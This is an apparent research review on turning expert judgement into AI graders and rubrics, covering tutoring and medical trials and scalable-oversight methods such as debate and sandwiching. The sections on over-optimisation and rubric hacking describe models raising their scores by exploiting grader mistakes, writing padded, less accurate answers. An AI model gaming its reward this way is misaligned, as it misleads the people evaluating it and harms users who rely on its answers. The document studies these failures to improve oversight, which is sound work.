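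The saving in labour could be large. If each grade took ten minutes, 100,000 grades would take about 16,700 hours, or 11 people working 30 hours a week for a year. Five thousand would take about 830 hours, which one person could do in a little over six months. These hours would not increase with the number of users, whereas full review of ChatGPT would need 6.7 million people permanently. But a detailed critique may take much longer than a score. If each critique took half an hour, 5,000 would take 2,500 hours, and labour would fall by a factor of less than seven instead of 20.

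Ye and Benton's "experts" were stronger language models, not people, and this is the main caveat to their results. Claude Opus can write pages of comments on thousands of stories, while a person gets tired and may not be able to put what is wrong into words. A small language model may also find it easier to imitate another language model than a human teacher. The researchers measured success by the same expert's scores, so the 80% means that Opus rated the stories higher, not necessarily that human readers would. They also ran each method only once or twice, on two tasks. The results are a good reason to try the method with human experts, but the 20-fold reduction in grades may not carry over, and only trials with people can show whether the resulting model helps them.

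### Why training goes too far

Over-optimisation happens because a distilled grader makes mistakes, and training favours the answers it mistakenly scores highly. Suppose that one in 100 of a model's answers would get top marks from the grader but the expert would reject it. If the model writes 100 answers and keeps the one the grader scores highest, there is a 63% chance (1 − 0.99^100) that at least one of the 100 is such an answer, and if so, it has a good chance of being kept. Reinforcement learning repeats this kind of selection thousands of times, and each time it makes the selected kind of answer more common.

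*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) used a large reward model in place of the human judge and trained smaller reward models to imitate it. When a model was then optimised against one of these imitations, its score from the large reward model rose, peaked and then fell. The peak was higher when the imitation was larger. Developers have since tried to limit this decline by averaging several reward models or by penalising the model being trained for moving too far from its starting point.

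How far is too far depends on how much feedback the grader has learned from. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, derive a rule for this:

greatest gain ∝ √min(ln M, K).

Here M is the number of comparisons and K measures how far training has moved the model from its starting point. More training helps while K is small, but once K passes roughly ln M, the comparisons can't improve the model any further and more training mostly exploits the grader's mistakes. Because of the logarithm, extra comparisons add little. Going from a thousand to a million doubles ln M, which raises the limit on the gain by only about 41%. In experiments with up to 300,000 comparisons, the rule explained 97% to 99% of the variation in results, although the judge was again a large reward model.

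Aouad and colleagues assume that the developer chooses all the comparisons in advance, without knowing which answers are good. A developer who returns to the expert during training can ask about answers that the grader has started to overrate, which often did not exist when training began. After learning from the snow correction, for example, a model might start asking every pupil what two numbers need to add up to, even in a lesson on angles. The original tutor never corrected this habit because the model did not have it yet.

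Ye and Benton found direct evidence that fresh feedback helps. They retrained the original model from scratch with story graders from different rounds of the loop, one at a time. Training with the second-round or third-round grader recovered the whole gap, but training with the first, which had learned only from the original model's answers, did not. All the graders agreed with the expert about equally well on the original model's answers, so a developer who tested them only on those answers would have had no warning that the first grader would do worse in training.

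Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, studied four rounds of collecting comparisons and retraining. Over-optimisation decreased from round to round but did not disappear, and for most methods the gains shrank after the third round. The best approach was to train each new reward model on the comparisons from all rounds so far, because the earlier comparisons remained useful. Their models had at most 410 million parameters, which is tiny by current standards, and a larger model again supplied the preferences.

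Distillation therefore still requires experts to return when the model changes, so their workload depends on the number of training rounds and new versions instead of the number of users. This is much better than full review, but a company that laid off its experts after the first round would be relying on judgements about a model it no longer uses.

### How models exploit rubrics

Rubrics are easier to inspect than reward models. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, presents rubrics as a middle ground between rigid tests and a single overall score. It argues that reducing a complicated aim to one number makes it easy for a model to score well for the wrong reasons. But rubric scores are still combined into one number, and a model can learn to exploit the grader or gaps in the rubric.

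*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) separated these two problems. The researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B on medical and scientific questions, with either GPT-4o-mini or the more accurate GPT-OSS-120B as the grader, and checked the results with a panel of three stronger models. With GPT-4o-mini, the training score rose steeply while the panel's score levelled off. In medicine, the share of criteria that GPT-4o-mini judged newly satisfied but all three panel models rejected grew from 39% to 65%. With GPT-OSS-120B as the grader, this share stayed between 15% and 21%.

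The graders made similar mistakes. In 32.9% of cases, a criterion had two parts and the reply satisfied only one. For example, if a criterion required the reply to correct a figure and ask a useful question, the grader might give full credit to a reply that only corrected the figure. In another 21.1%, the reply was on the right topic but lacked the specific claim required. Splitting criteria into single, precise items should help with both problems, although the rubric would take longer to write.

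A better grader did not solve the second problem. The researchers asked the panel to compare the original medical model to the one trained with GPT-OSS-120B. The panel preferred the trained model on 85.8% of questions when it used the rubrics, but preferred the original on 78.4% when it judged overall quality without them. On seven-point scales, the trained model's answers scored 1.07 points higher than the original's for completeness, but 2.91 lower for conciseness, 1.10 lower for relevance and 0.85 lower for factual correctness.

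This is probably because rubrics mostly reward answers for including things. In the rubrics that Mahmoud and colleagues examined, 90.2% of the weight went to including something and only 8.6% to avoiding something or getting it right. Doctors' own rubrics in HealthBench were more balanced, at 76.1% and 22.5%. Listing facts that an answer should contain is easier than listing all the ways it could mislead someone, so a model can improve its score by writing longer answers with more facts, some of them false. The judges without rubrics were also AIs, and doctors might value the extra detail more than they did. Still, the finding casts some doubt on the HealthBench gains that Gunjal, a co-author of Mahmoud's, had reported a year earlier, since those scores also came from rubrics.

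Two later papers propose remedies. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) leaves out random criteria at each training step, so that the model doesn't keep training against the same list. *RubricArmor* (2026) tries to find and repair faults in a rubric before training begins. Experts can also write more criteria about what to avoid. This takes extra time, but it may be the best use of a tutor's experience, because tutors have seen how a plausible explanation can confuse a pupil. For example, LearnLM's most common fault was asking too many questions, which would have been hard to predict from its instructions alone.

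### More labels or better ones

A developer with a fixed budget must choose between many cheap judgements and a few good ones. Mallen and Belrose (2024), in *Balancing Label Quantity and Quality for Scalable Elicitation*, tested this choice on yes-or-no questions about language, common sense and science. They assumed a correct label cost $1 and a less reliable one, produced by a small model, cost 10 cents. They trained a larger model on the cheap labels, then on the correct ones.

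The best mix of cheap and good labels depended on the budget. With $65, the researchers got the highest accuracy, 70%, by buying only cheap labels. With $257, the best mix was nine cheap labels in ten, which reached 77%. With $1,025, it was three in ten, which reached 82%, and with $4,097, buying only good labels was best and reached 87%. A model learns roughly what the task is from cheap labels, but beyond some point, adding more of them helps less than adding a few correct ones.

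Larger models needed fewer good labels. A set of 256 or 1,024 labels was not reliably enough for an 8-billion-parameter model on a broad knowledge test, but it drew out most of a 70-billion-parameter model's knowledge. GPT-4o-mini reached 92% with about ten examples, the fewest that OpenAI's training service accepted. This supports Shlegeris's suggestion that developers of very capable models might do best to buy fewer labels and spend more on each. However, the models could probably already produce most of the answers, and the examples mainly specified the question. A small set of labels cannot give a model facts about a particular pupil that were missing from its earlier training.

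More recent results suggest that the quality of feedback depends on more than correctness. Ye and Benton's written critiques were much more useful than scores alone, and Misra and colleagues' thorough edits were far better to imitate than partial ones, at least for summaries. If gains grow as slowly as Aouad and colleagues find, a developer who already has 100,000 quick comparisons would probably gain more by paying experts to explain some of them than by buying another 100,000.

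## What distilled expertise does for people who never meet the expert

Ye and Benton's models improved according to another AI's scores. But someone who pays for expert feedback usually wants outcomes such as pupils learning more or patients recovering sooner, with no expert in the conversation. How well this works seems to depend on whether the system offers the experts' knowledge to a less expert human, who decides what to do with it, or talks to the user directly. A tutor can ignore a bad suggestion, but a pupil talking to the system directly may not know that an explanation is bad.

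### Expert advice for less expert tutors

Tutor CoPilot is a tool that suggests replies to human tutors while they teach mathematics by text chat. It builds on Wang, Zhang and colleagues' work, in which experienced teachers described their reasoning aloud and the researchers turned it into instructions for GPT-4. Wang, Ribeiro and colleagues (2025), in *Tutor CoPilot*, describe what happens in a lesson:

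1. The tutor presses a button to ask for help.
2. The software takes the ten most recent messages, replaces names with placeholders, and adds the lesson's topic and a teaching strategy, such as simplifying the question.
3. GPT-4 writes suggested replies, and the tutor sees three, each based on a different strategy.
4. The tutor can use a suggestion, edit it, ask for a new version or pick another strategy from a list.

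The teachers' expertise reaches GPT-4 only through its prompt. Nobody trained GPT-4 on their replies or changed its weights, the internal numbers that training adjusts. This approach takes few resources and is easy to revise, and a developer can give the same instructions to a newer model. However, the instructions leave out whatever the teachers could not put into words.

The researchers tested the tool from March to May 2024 with FEV Tutor, an American tutoring company, and nine schools in a southern school district. They randomly chose which tutors got access. The platform matched each pupil with whichever tutor was free, so the same child could have a tutor with the tool one day and one without it the next. Their main measure was the share of sessions in which the pupil passed an "exit ticket", a short test that decides whether they move on to the next topic.

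| Tutors | Passed, tutor without the tool | Passed, tutor with the tool | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 62% | 66% | 4 |
| Lower-rated | 56% | 65% | 9 |
| Less experienced | 61% | 68% | 7 |

The overall gain is statistically solid, but the pattern by rating is less certain. In the analysis behind these figures, the lowest-rated third of tutors gained 5.9 points more than the highest-rated third, as one would expect if the tool supplied something that weaker tutors lacked. However, the standard error was 3.6, so the difference could be due to chance.

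Tutors used the tool in about 29% of the sessions where they had it. If it made no difference in the other sessions, the gain where they used it was about 14 points (4 ÷ 0.29), as Wang, Ribeiro and colleagues also estimate. That may be too high, because tutors with access also had extra training that could have improved their teaching even when they didn't use the tool. In it, they studied expert replies to real mistakes. The researchers think any such effect was small, because all the company's tutors had already had similar training.

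The tutors' messages changed in the direction the experts would have wanted. With the tool, the odds that a message asked the pupil to explain their reasoning were 10% higher, and the odds of generic praise were about 9% lower. But no group of tutors was given GPT-4 without the teachers' instructions, so the trial cannot separate the value of the expertise from the value of access to a capable model.

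The researchers estimate that Tutor CoPilot costs about $20 per tutor per year. They paid $1,420 in language model fees for 429 tutors over two months, or $3.31 each, and multiplied by six. This excludes the cost of building the tool, training the tutors and paying their wages. For comparison, they cite an estimate of at least $4,800 per teacher per year for a coaching programme. Tutor CoPilot therefore makes it very cheap to give tutors expert advice, but each pupil still needs a tutor.

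### The missing effect on end-of-year tests

The tool had no significant effect on pupils' end-of-year mathematics scores, which the researchers had originally registered as their outcome. They turned to exit tickets because pupils switched tutors so often that most had little exposure to the tool. For a pupil whose tutor had access to it in every session, the estimated effect on the end-of-year test was −0.004 standard deviations (95% interval about −0.10 to +0.09).

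The researchers expected only a small benefit, and that interval is too wide to rule it out. Over 30 sessions, a gain of four percentage points means 1.2 more exit tickets passed (30 × 0.04). In the previous year's data, each exit ticket passed was associated with a score 0.02 standard deviations higher on the end-of-year test, so a full year with the tool might add 0.024 standard deviations. The researchers calculate that a trial would need about 16,000 pupils to detect an effect that small. Even 0.024 could be too high, because pupils who pass more exit tickets may also work harder, which could raise their test scores separately.

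The preprint of *Tutor CoPilot* (Wang, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2024) describes the same trial as involving 900 tutors and 1,800 pupils, whereas the November 2025 version has 783 tutors and 1,013 pupils. The preprint counted the tutors first assigned to a group and the pupils the district had put forward. The later version counts only people who took part in at least one session in the study. Both analyse the same 4,136 sessions and report the same gain of four points.

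The trial provides little evidence about what would happen if GPT-4's suggestions went straight to pupils. Some tutors found the suggestions "too smart" for the child's age and simplified them before sending. The researchers also cite their earlier finding that a language model left to choose its own strategy tends to repeat itself, while experienced teachers vary their approach. The tutor's job included choosing among the suggestions, which a pupil is poorly placed to do.

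### Guided Learning in Sierra Leone

Guided Learning, a feature of Google's Gemini chatbot, talks to pupils directly, mostly asking questions and giving hints instead of supplying answers. In June 2026, Ghahramani of Google DeepMind announced the results of a trial in 12 junior secondary schools (*Measuring the impact of learning with AI in Sierra Leone and beyond*, 2026). Google and Fab AI's *Teaching with Gemini* (2026) gives the details. Fab AI, an education technology organisation, led the evaluation.

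The trial enrolled 1,763 pupils in 48 mathematics classes. Within each school and year group, the researchers randomly assigned half the classes to use Guided Learning in two of their four weekly lessons for eight weeks. The other classes carried on as usual. An outside company, Oxford MeasurEd, wrote the pre-tests and post-tests and scored them without knowing which classes had used Gemini.

Pupils in the Guided Learning classes finished 0.258 standard deviations ahead, with a 95% interval from 0.027 to 0.488. This intention-to-treat estimate compares the classes as assigned, however much each pupil used Gemini. The effect would move an average pupil from the 50th percentile to the 60th. Ghahramani equates the eight-week gain to between 1.2 and 1.7 years of typical progress in low- and middle-income countries. The conversion implies that pupils there gain only about 0.15 to 0.22 standard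 deviations a year.

The estimate is also uncertain. It covers the 1,423 pupils who took both tests and adjusts for their starting scores, because the Guided Learning classes began slightly behind. Without that adjustment, the difference among all 1,637 pupils who took the final test was 0.216 and not statistically significant. Adjusting for starting scores is normal practice and usually gives a better estimate, but the interval still runs from almost no effect to a very large one.

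Pupils who were already good at mathematics gained most. The researchers' estimates can be written as

effect = 0.250 + 0.195 × starting score,

where the starting score is in standard deviations and zero is roughly average. A pupil one standard deviation above average gained about 0.45, and a pupil one below gained about 0.06. The year groups differed too. In grade 8 the Guided Learning classes did about 0.35 better than the others, but in grade 7 they did 0.08 worse. There were only 16 grade 7 classes, so that small loss is uncertain, but the younger pupils show no sign of the benefit that the average suggests.

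This is nearly the opposite of the Tutor CoPilot trial, where the gains seemed largest for pupils with weaker tutors. The difference may be because a pupil needs to know some mathematics to answer Gemini's questions, whereas a tutor can turn a suggestion into something the pupil can follow. Google and Fab AI suspect that motivation, reading and familiarity with computers held weaker pupils back. Reading may matter less than they think, since pupils' initial reading scores did not predict how much they gained.

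### How much credit the distilled expertise deserves

The teachers in Sierra Leone had a day's training in planning lessons around Gemini, set the learning objectives and wrote the prompts that pupils started with. Pupils worked in pairs, one typing and the other taking notes, while the teacher went around helping those who were stuck. One teacher described pupils calling from all sides, "Mister, please come and help me here." The teacher then led a discussion and summed up the lesson. Each school also had a field monitor who charged the devices and dealt with technical problems.

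Google and Fab AI say the intervention was "not a technological fix" and call the teachers' contributions as essential as Gemini's. In the trial's registered plan, Fab AI says the wider series of trials is about "teacher-supported" uses of AI. Teachers also made sure that pupils used the system. In the trial, 69% of pupils reached the requested 12 hours, whereas voluntary uptake of new educational tools is often around 5%, according to research that Google and Fab AI cite. A pupil using Guided Learning on a phone at home has no teacher to plan the lesson or notice if they stop.

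The trial does not establish that distilled teaching expertise caused the gain, because it had no comparison classes that used an ordinary chatbot, and none that did the same structured lessons in pairs without AI. Teachers of both sets of classes had the same training, so training alone is unlikely to explain the difference. But only the Guided Learning classes were supposed to use the new lesson format, so the format could have contributed.

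It is also unclear how much of Guided Learning came from experts. Ghahramani says Google tuned it to build understanding and based it on years of research into teaching, but he doesn't say how much of that tuning used teachers' feedback. The transcripts fit his description: 76% of Gemini's messages contained guiding questions and 2% gave direct solutions. However, another Gemini model classified the messages.

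Some evidence suggests that the tuning matters. *Faster Completion, Less Learning* (2026) used records from ALEKS, a commercial learning platform, and concluded that generative AI had reduced both the time students spent on mathematics problems and the knowledge they built. Four of its authors work for the company that owns ALEKS. If a chatbot that hands over answers can reduce learning, it is probably worth building in good teachers' habit of asking questions. The results from Sierra Leone are good evidence that a teacher with such a system can do better than a teacher without one, but weak evidence about the system on its own.

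### Doctors' criteria in HealthBench

Medicine has a more direct record of what experts contributed. HealthBench, which OpenAI released in May 2025, contains 5,000 health conversations, each with its own rubric. Fierce Healthcare's *OpenAI pushes further into healthcare with release of HealthBench* reports that 262 doctors who had practised in 60 countries helped to build it, and that the rubrics contain 48,562 criteria, nearly ten per conversation. A language model grades the answers, so no doctor has to read them.

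According to *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (2026), the automated grader agrees with doctors about as often as they agree with one another, with both rates ranging from 55% to 75%. Matching doctors' agreement with one another is a reasonable standard for replacing one more doctor's opinion, but a low one. If the disagreements were all independent mistakes, even 75% agreement would mean that each doctor was right only about 85% of the time. More likely, many doctors had different ideas of a good answer, in which case the grader has learned one defensible view among several.

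OpenAI claimed when it launched HealthBench that its models "already outperform experts in writing responses to examples tested in our benchmark", as HTN's *OpenAI introduces HealthBench benchmark for evaluating capabilities of health AI systems* (2025) reports. But doctors do not usually write with a rubric of ten points in mind, and Mahmoud and colleagues found that HealthBench's rubrics mostly reward an answer for including things. That favours a long, thorough answer over the short one a busy doctor might give.

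A high average can also hide bad answers. *Reasoning LLMs in the Medical Domain* (2025), a survey, notes that the best models had doubled their average HealthBench scores within a year, but that their worst-case performance was about a third lower. It also reports that they were still unreliable in emergencies and at asking for missing information. Newer models may well be better than these, which date from early 2025, but the gap between average and worst-case performance still matters because each patient relies on a single answer.

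In April 2026 OpenAI added HealthBench Professional, which uses clinicians' real conversations with chatbots. OpenMFM's *HealthBench Professional* (2026), a set of teaching slides, describes 525 tasks chosen from 15,079 candidates, each reviewed by at least three doctors. OpenAI says GPT-5.4 outscored doctors on these tasks even when the doctors had unlimited time and internet access, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI says its new ChatGPT for Clinicians outperforms doctors on clinical tasks*. OpenAI made both the test and the model. The tasks are also selected difficult cases, so the result does not show how the model compares with doctors in everyday medical work.

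*A rubric-based controlled comparison of frontier language models* (2026) also grades models on clinical tasks and criteria that experts wrote. Its design responds partly to a 2025 finding that models became less accurate as evidence about a patient accumulated, plausibly because early misjudgements carried forward. A rubric that grades only one reply could easily miss this decline.

### Good answers and better health

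HealthBench's conversations are either computer-generated or written by people trying to expose a model's weaknesses, so the benchmark can't show whether a model's replies improve patients' health. A good score shows that a reply contains what doctors wanted, but to benefit from it, a sick person also has to describe the right symptoms, understand the reply and act on it.

Suppose that people describe their symptoms well enough 80% of the time, that the AI gives them good advice 90% of the time, and that they follow good advice 70% of the time. Only about 50% get good advice and follow it (0.8 × 0.9 × 0.7). If the AI gave good advice 99% of the time, that would be a great success on a test like HealthBench, but the share would rise only to 55%. Helping people describe their symptoms might do more. The treatment also has to work, which no rubric for conversations can guarantee.

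The same gap appeared in the Tutor CoPilot trial, where there was a clear gain on exit tickets but no visible gain in end-of-year scores. HealthBench is one step further from the result people care about, because it measures only what the model wrote, while an exit ticket measures something the pupil did. HealthBench scores are useful for comparing models and finding faults, but showing that an AI makes patients healthier requires a trial that follows patients.

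### What the transfer loses

An expert in the room has information about the person that the system lacks. In the Tutor CoPilot trial, GPT-4 received ten messages and the lesson's topic, but not the whiteboard the pupil was working on. The researchers kept the extract short to protect privacy, although tutors in their pilot studies preferred the suggestions when GPT-4 received more of the conversation.

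But many human experts don't know the person either. Pupils at FEV Tutor changed tutors often, which the researchers thought might explain why the pupils' opinions of their tutors did not improve. A system that kept a pupil's full history could have more information than a tutor who had just met the child, and Eedi's second trial is testing whether such a history helps. A system can also ask for missing information, as a good doctor does with a new patient, though models in 2025 did not do this reliably. Keeping a longer history also means less privacy and, in Grow Therapy's experience, more sycophancy.

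Transfer can also erase the views of a minority of experts. In the HealthBench data, 186 doctors made 60,896 judgements on 29,511 cases, where a case is one criterion applied to one response. They disagreed on 22.5% of cases. With about two judgements per case, a disagreement was usually one doctor against another, so there was often no majority to follow. A rare insight may not be recorded at all. If one doctor in ten would notice a particular danger, two doctors chosen at random would both miss it 81% of the time (0.9²), and three would all miss it 73% of the time. HealthBench also has a subset built on 34 criteria that several doctors endorsed. Requiring agreement makes the scores more dependable but excludes a correct objection that only one doctor raised.

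The best answer is to keep the disagreement. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* cites researchers who argue that evaluations should model disagreement instead of forcing a consensus. A developer could record how the experts split and train the model to tell a patient when doctors differ and why. In that respect the patient might be better off than with a single doctor, who may not mention that a colleague would advise differently. But this works only for disagreements that the developer collected, and it takes more than two doctors per case to tell a reasonable minority view from a mistake.

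Some cases never came up when the experts gave their feedback. A HealthBench rubric for chest pain doesn't help with a rash, and the teachers behind Tutor CoPilot described how they respond to mistakes in school mathematics, not to a child who is too upset to work. Wang, Ribeiro and colleagues warn that their results may not hold for other pupils or places, or for more experienced tutors. The weak results for younger and lower-scoring pupils in Sierra Leone show that a method can work on average and still fail some of the people it was meant for.

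On the other hand, a language model has learned a great deal that experts never taught it. One teacher in Sierra Leone told the researchers that Gemini had offered to explain the laws of indices in Krio, the country's most widely spoken language, and then did so. Probably no one had prepared that lesson. The anecdote shows how far a model can extend a teaching method beyond its examples, but not whether the explanation was good. A model may write just as fluently when it is wrong, so the developer still needs experts to read a sample of conversations from new kinds of users.

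Finally, nobody in the conversation may be answerable for the result. A tutor who sends one of GPT-4's suggestions chose to send it and can correct it in the next message. The doctors who wrote HealthBench's criteria never approved an answer to any particular patient, so it would be unfair to blame them for one. The products reflect this difference. OpenAI announced its claim to outperform doctors along with ChatGPT for Clinicians. That product is available to verified doctors, pharmacists and some other health professionals in the United States, who remain responsible for their patients.

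The most plausible substitute is to hold the company responsible for the system as a whole, much as a drug maker is responsible for a medicine it sells to people it never meets. A company can test its system, monitor complaints, withdraw a faulty version and pay for harm on a scale that no individual doctor could. This could protect users from faults that affect many people. It is less help to someone who followed one bad piece of advice, because no doctor will check on them afterwards and they would first have to realise for themselves that the advice was bad.

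## Scalable oversight: helping people judge what they could not judge alone

Scalable oversight tries to give people enough help to judge an AI's answers well. They need help because someone who follows a chatbot's bad advice often doesn't know enough to see that it is bad, and a model that imitates experts is of little use on questions too hard for the experts. Most of the help comes from AI, so people also have to decide how much to trust that help.

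The term "scalable oversight" has changed meaning. Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016), in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, used it for objectives that are impractical to evaluate often during training. One of their examples is a cleaning robot that should throw away a stray sweet wrapper but keep a stray phone. The owner can easily tell whether the robot chose correctly, but doesn't want to be asked about every object. By 2022, *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* was applying the term to systems that may outperform their supervisors, while citing the 2016 paper. When Scult and colleagues use the term for monitoring Grow Therapy's AI coach, their meaning is closer to the 2016 one.

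### Four methods for one engineering report

A town councillor with no training in engineering might ask an AI whether an old footbridge can carry a three-tonne maintenance vehicle. The AI writes 40 pages and concludes that the bridge can carry 3.6 tonnes. The calculation on page 31 uses the steel beams' original thickness of 12 mm, but a survey in the appendix found that rust had reduced them to 8 mm. If strength falls in proportion to thickness, the true limit is 2.4 tonnes. The councillor could follow this reasoning, but she would probably never notice the discrepancy by herself.

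The simplest way to help the councillor is to give her a critique written by AI. Another AI, or the same one in a new conversation, lists the report's faults, including the two different thicknesses. She then has to compare two pages instead of studying 40. This assumes that the critic can find the fault and will report it, that checking a fault is much easier than finding one, and that the councillor can dismiss bad criticism. If the critic claims that the steel is the wrong grade, she may not know whether to believe it. In a more ambitious version, recursive reward modelling, people also train the critic, with the help of an AI that criticises its critiques.

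In debate, which Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed in *AI Safety via Debate* (2018), two equally capable AIs argue opposite sides and the councillor picks the winner. Training rewards the winner at the loser's expense. An AI that defends the 3.6-tonne limit can expect its opponent to cite the survey, so it has a reason not to rely on the old thickness. Debate assumes that it is harder to lie convincingly than to refute a lie. This assumption could fail if the lie is short and the refutation takes ten pages, or if the honest side knows that a long argument is wrong but can't find the faulty step.

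Amplification splits the question into parts. One AI assistant finds the vehicle's weight, another the present thickness of the beams and a third the right formula. Any of them can split its part further. The councillor then combines answers that are each simple enough to judge. This assumes that the parts are easier than the whole and that few answers are wrong. If a question has 20 parts and each answer is right 95% of the time, independently of the others, all 20 are right only 36% of the time (0.95²⁰). Some faults can also be found only by comparing parts. The calculation on page 31 and the survey in the appendix could each be correct on its own, and the conclusion would still be wrong if nobody compared them.

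Weak-to-strong training leaves the councillor's judgement as it is. She marks many engineering reports as sound or unsound, with some mistakes, and a developer trains a stronger model on her marks. The developer hopes that the model, which already knows a lot about bridges, will learn what she was trying to mark instead of copying her mistakes. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023), Burns, Izmailov and colleagues at OpenAI trained GPT-4 on labels from a model about as capable as GPT-2. When the training also encouraged GPT-4 to trust its own confident answers, it performed close to the level of GPT-3.5 on language tasks. The method assumes that the stronger model already has the relevant knowledge and that the weak judge's mistakes do not form a pattern that is easy to learn. If the councillor always approves reports with neat diagrams, the model may learn to do the same. She also has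 no direct way to tell whether the model has become a better judge than she is.

### Sandwiching, and the experiment from 2022

To test any of these methods, researchers need to know whether the non-expert reached the right answer. Ajeya Cotra proposed a way to find out in *The case for aligning narrowly superhuman models* (2021). Researchers choose a task on which a model knows more than ordinary people but less than experts, so it is sandwiched between them. In her medical example, people without medical training try to make a language model give only appropriate advice, without asking a clinician or reading the medical literature. Experts don't help, but they judge the result afterwards.

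The non-experts in a sandwiching experiment are in roughly the position everyone would be in with a more capable AI. They can question it and compare its answers, but they can't be certain when it is wrong. They also have to decide for themselves when the model has become reliable enough. But in the experiment, experts can check the result before it does any harm. If a method kept passing that check on many tasks and with increasingly capable models, researchers would have some reason to trust it where no expert can check.

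*Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* reported a simplified experiment of this kind. Participants answered four-choice questions from two tests. MMLU consists largely of questions from practice exams in school, university and professional subjects. QuALITY asks about stories of around 5,000 words, which take 15 to 30 minutes to read, but the researchers allowed only five minutes. Five people worked on each test. They answered 100 questions with a 52-billion-parameter AI assistant they could chat with freely, then another 100 without it.

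| Who answered | MMLU | QuALITY, five minutes |
|---|---|---|
| Person alone | 57.2% | 48.6% |
| AI alone, asked directly | 57.2% | 59.2% |
| AI alone, with the best prompting method | 65.6% | 66.9% |
| Person with AI | 75.4% | 76.8% |
| Four people with AI, votes weighted by confidence | 78.0% | 86.0% |
| Experts (published estimates) | 90.0% | 93.5% |

People with the assistant scored about ten points higher than the AI at its best, and much higher than they did alone. One person with the AI closed about 55% of the gap between an unaided person's score and the estimated expert score on MMLU, and 63% on QuALITY. Participants found it useful to ask the AI for separate facts before asking for an answer, to put each option to it as a true-or-false question, and to restart the conversation to see whether it would contradict itself. For the QuALITY stories, they asked for quotations they could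 look up.

The experiment was easier than Cotra's proposal in several ways. The questions came with answer keys, so no experts took part. Participants saw the correct answer after each question and could learn which tactics worked, which would be impossible when supervising an AI on questions without known answers. The researchers also left out the best participant in each group, who had scored 84% on MMLU or 89% on QuALITY without help. This was reasonable because people who already outperform the AI cannot stand in for non-experts, but it also removed the people the AI was least likely to help.

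Some participants also trusted the AI too much. When the weighted vote reached the maximum confidence of 99%, its answer was right only 81% of the time on MMLU and 88% on QuALITY.

*Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) suggests a less encouraging explanation for the MMLU result. Its reanalysis of the conversations found that participants were less likely to be right when they exchanged more than one message with the assistant. They may have done well simply by answering the questions they knew and accepting the AI's answers to the rest.

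Suppose a person knows the answers to 40 of 100 four-choice questions and guesses the rest, getting about 55 right. An AI that is right 60% of the time on every kind of question gets 60. If she answers the questions she knows and copies the AI on the rest, she gets 76 (40 + 0.6 × 60) without catching a single mistake by the AI. These three scores are close to what the experiment found. But if the AI were right 95% of the time, her knowledge would raise the score only from 95 to 97, so the benefit would nearly disappear as AI improved.

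The reanalysis doesn't prove that this is what happened. People may talk longer about questions they find harder, so the difficulty could have caused both the long conversations and the mistakes. Recchia and colleagues also grant that their explanation doesn't cover the QuALITY result, where the person can search the story and the AI has read all of it, giving them different strengths. Still, a good score for a person working with an AI is weak evidence of oversight unless the person did better than someone who just believed the AI whenever in doubt.

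### Debate with people as judges

Early experiments on debate gave mixed results. In 2022, short debates did not help people answer hard questions about the QuALITY stories. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) reported better results from debates in which only the debaters could read the story. Human judges reached 88% accuracy with debate, against 60% without it, and AI judges reached 76%, against 48%. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) found that debate helped AI judges less when the debaters had no hidden text to quote from, and that it then did not consistently beat having the judge answer directly.

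A hidden text makes the judge's task easier in one respect, because a quotation can settle the question. Experts do not always have such simple evidence to show a judge who knows less than they do. Two later studies had human judges assess factual claims about the world, and both compared debate with "consultancy", in which a single AI argues for one answer, which may be wrong.

Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, recruited people with either mainstream or sceptical views on COVID-19 and asked them to judge claims about it. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, chose ten scientific and technological subjects that few people know well, such as the history of supersonic aircraft. The debaters, both Claude Opus 4.5, had three turns of up to 100 words each.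 The five experiments included 507 people, about half of whom started with a false belief about the general subject.

| Study and method | Judges right before | Judges right after |
|---|---|---|
| Rahman and colleagues, debate | 63.2% | 70.1% |
| Rahman and colleagues, consultancy (judges with mainstream views) | 63.4% | 55.9% |
| Carro and colleagues, debate | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| Carro and colleagues, consultancy | 51.3% | 48.8% |
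| Carro and colleagues, debate with a confidence-weighted group vote | 45.8% | 65.3% |

In both studies, debate made people more accurate and consultancy did not. In Carro and colleagues' study, consultancy still made people more confident. In the COVID-19 study, debate improved accuracy by about seven points, as much for people with sceptical views as for those with mainstream views. This matters because a method that only confirmed what people already thought would be useless for oversight.

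The 16-point gain from debate in Carro and colleagues' study is less impressive than it looks, because the judges started below chance and ended only a little above it. The claims came in pairs, one true and one false, so guessing would score 50% on average. The percentages fit 38 correct answers out of 92 before the debate and 53 afterwards, and with 92 people a true rate of 50% could easily produce a score of 57.6%. For the same reason, the difference between the final scores for debate and consultancy could be due to chance. Carro and colleagues also wrote the claims themselves, and no experts in the relevant fields checked them.

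Carro and colleagues got their best human result by combining people's votes, weighted by each person's confidence after the debate. Letting people discuss the debate with one another added nothing. Of the judgements people made alone or before a group discussion, 61.3% were right. Among the 27.6% made with at least 85% confidence, 75.0% were right. A service could keep these confident judgements and send the rest to an expert, although a quarter of those it kept would still be wrong.

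An ordinary user could skip the debate and simply ask an AI. Carro and colleagues also tested other models as judges, and the commercial ones chose the true claim about 84% to 93% of the time before reading any debate. A person who accepted Gemini 3 Flash's first answer would have done far better than one who read a debate between two copies of a stronger model. Debate could still be useful, because it is meant for cases where nobody can rely on the AI's first answer. But it has yet to be shown to help people on questions that current AI systems find hard.

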